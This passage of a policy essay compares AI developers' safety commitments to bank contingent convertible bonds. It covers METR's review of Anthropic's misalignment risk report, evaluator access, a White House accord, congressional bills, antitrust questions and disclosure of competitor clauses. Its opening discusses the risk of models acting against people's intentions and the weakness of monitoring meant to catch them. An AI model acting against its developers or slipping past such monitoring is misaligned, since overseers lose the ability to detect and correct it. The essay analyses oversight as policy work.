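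METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 20 October, gives a better idea of what outsiders can add. METR examined Anthropic's claim that, as of July, there was a low risk of catastrophic harm from its models acting against people's intentions. METR's best guess was that the claim was right, mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause such harm, and less because of Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. But it called the risk report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

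METR and Anthropic agreed on the level of risk for July's models, but METR's reason for agreeing will weaken as the models improve. Examples that Anthropic withheld from the published report also led METR to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

On 15 October, five days before the review came out, Anthropic had announced closer access for METR. Six METR staff have employee-like access, according to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), which compares them to the examiners whom bank supervisors station inside large banks. Anthropic cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish. OpenAI's four agreements are with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each evaluator works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI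 can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

METR has access similar to a bank examiner's but lacks the same authority. A bank examiner works for a supervisor that can give the bank orders and can't be dismissed by it. METR is there at the company's invitation, and it can report that a model has crossed a threshold but can't make the resulting duty take effect. Because METR works with both companies, their results should be easier to compare, but a flaw in its methods could mislead both at once.

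The White House commitments extend outside checks to more firms. Mascellino (2026) reports in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* that six companies signed a voluntary accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight on 29 September 2026. "Super Intelligence" is the administration's name for all AI. According to Reuters, the companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for internal controls are not due until 31 January 2027, so the auditors may start work a month before they have standards to audit against. Bank auditors have accounting rules to apply, and even those rules left room for Lehman to understate its debt through "Repo 105" transactions.

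*Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves". The commitments could become stricter. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reported that the White House was considering whether to turn the framework into binding regulation.

### Terms a developer cannot change alone

McDonald's contract fixes both triggers and the number of shares when the bank issues the bond, and the bank cannot adjust them later except for technical changes such as share splits. The terms can therefore go out of date, and the bond might convert even though the bank has since raised plenty of equity and its capital is strong. To address this, McDonald limits the bond's term to five years. When the bank replaces it, regulators can reconsider how much capital the bank needs and set new triggers.

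AI developers could borrow this arrangement by promising not to loosen a threshold before a stated date. Five years would be far too long, since Anthropic issued five versions of its policy within seven months, but even one year would prevent a company from relaxing a duty days before it took effect. Anthropic could also require the Long-Term Benefit Trust's consent to any loosening, whereas it now only has to consult the trust. But a threshold written today may measure the wrong thing next year, as Anthropic argued when it dropped its fixed tests. Letting a company tighten its terms at any time but loosen them only on a set date would partly answer this objection.

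Laws are harder to escape. Amodei's September plan needs government help to go beyond its first step, the outside evaluators. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that commercial incentives can make the risks worse, but asks whether the industry should be allowed to regulate itself at all. Karpf points out that Anthropic was leading the race and preparing to go public when Amodei called for a slower one. A leader's proposal to slow down may be sincere and still protect the leader's position, which is a good reason to have someone else set the terms.

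Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) compares three major proposals from members of Congress, none of which was law on 4 December. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws.

| Proposal | What distinguishes it | Closest CoCo design |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (Representative Lori Trahan) | no binding federal safety standards | a regulator's trigger without a stated level |
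| MONITOR Act (Senator Adam Schiff) | government approval before an advanced model's release | a regulator's trigger that the issuer has to clear first |
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | government evaluators inside companies, liability for developers, possible limits on how fast capabilities grow | a regulator's trigger with resident examiners and a penalty |

Under the FRONTIER Act, developers would have to guess when the regulator would act, as investors do with CoCos that a regulator can trigger. The MONITOR Act would remove the problem of a hesitant regulator by putting the burden on the developer, who could not release a model without the regulator's approval. But approval at release comes late if the danger lies in how a company uses its model internally, for example to build the next one.

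The SAFE AI Act, which has the strongest penalty, would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. This liability depends on a developer's own models, so a rival's failure neither triggers nor cancels it. In the precaution example, it restores the full gain of 20 from taking care, however many rivals there are, provided the expected damages are as large as the cost of a pause. But a company cannot pay damages greater than its assets, and its shareholders can lose only their stake. The proposal's limits on capability growth would work before any harm occurred, though they would also need a measure that is hard to game.

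Timing is also a problem. The draft has only one Republican backer, and most of its measures would start 18 months after passage. If Congress passed it early in 2027, those measures would begin in the second half of 2028, but Amodei's warning in September concerned the following six to twelve months.

### When rivals agree to slow down

Until there is a law, developers could bind one another by agreement, which would also solve the problem of each waiting for a rival to go first. But American antitrust law generally forbids competitors from agreeing to restrict what they sell, because customers may pay more or get worse products when companies stop competing.

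On 18 September 2026, six days after the leaders' statements in favour of slower progress, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that this public support amounted to an illegal agreement (Associated Press, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*, 2026). Normally only an agreement would be illegal, but four leaders who endorse the same policy in one day may instead have influenced one another or reacted separately to the same events. The case therefore depends on a distinction much like the one between a cascade and a common shock.

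Dario Amodei asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver for talks on safety, while Sam Altman said that safety work need not wait for one. Most of the antitrust experts who answered a question from the US Chamber of Commerce, a business group, opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators (the Chamber's *AI & Antitrust*, 2026). Under an exemption, companies could use safety talks to divide up customers or delay products for profit.

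The threat of an antitrust lawsuit favours some designs. Sharing a technique for detecting dangerous behaviour seems fairly safe, because it does not reduce what anyone sells, whereas a joint limit on capability is close to what the subscribers complained about. Kaplan describes Pachocki's limits as something each developer would adopt individually, which may help in court but leaves each developer free to drop them. Companies that obey a limit set by law have not made an agreement with each other, so legislation would solve both the antitrust problem and the amendment problem.

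### Publishing who depends on whom

Regulators could not trace a likely cascade among European banks because they did not systematically collect information on who held whose CoCos, as Balter and colleagues noted. The equivalent for AI would be a public list of competitor clauses. For each clause, a developer would name the rivals that count, the evidence it would accept about them, and how much of its duty could change. An outsider could then work through the list, as in Granovetter's example, to see how many other companies would be released from their duties if one loosened its own.

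Anthropic's three proposed measurements cover activity inside one company and would not reveal these links. OpenAI has promised to announce any adjustment it makes because of a rival, but that helps only after the fact. A list of the links would take little work to produce, since the clauses are already in published policies. The vague parts most need clarifying. For example, Anthropic could state what would count as "clear evidence" that no competitor is close.

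The main objection to precise conditions is that each developer would know exactly what excuse it needs. If OpenAI announced that it could loosen its requirements after a release by one named rival, its staff would have a reason to look hard for faults in that rival's protections. Plaintiffs might also cite a published list of conditions as evidence that competitors were coordinating. Both risks are smaller if developers disclose the conditions to a regulator or to assessors such as METR, who could publish how far a lapse would spread without naming the company that would start it.
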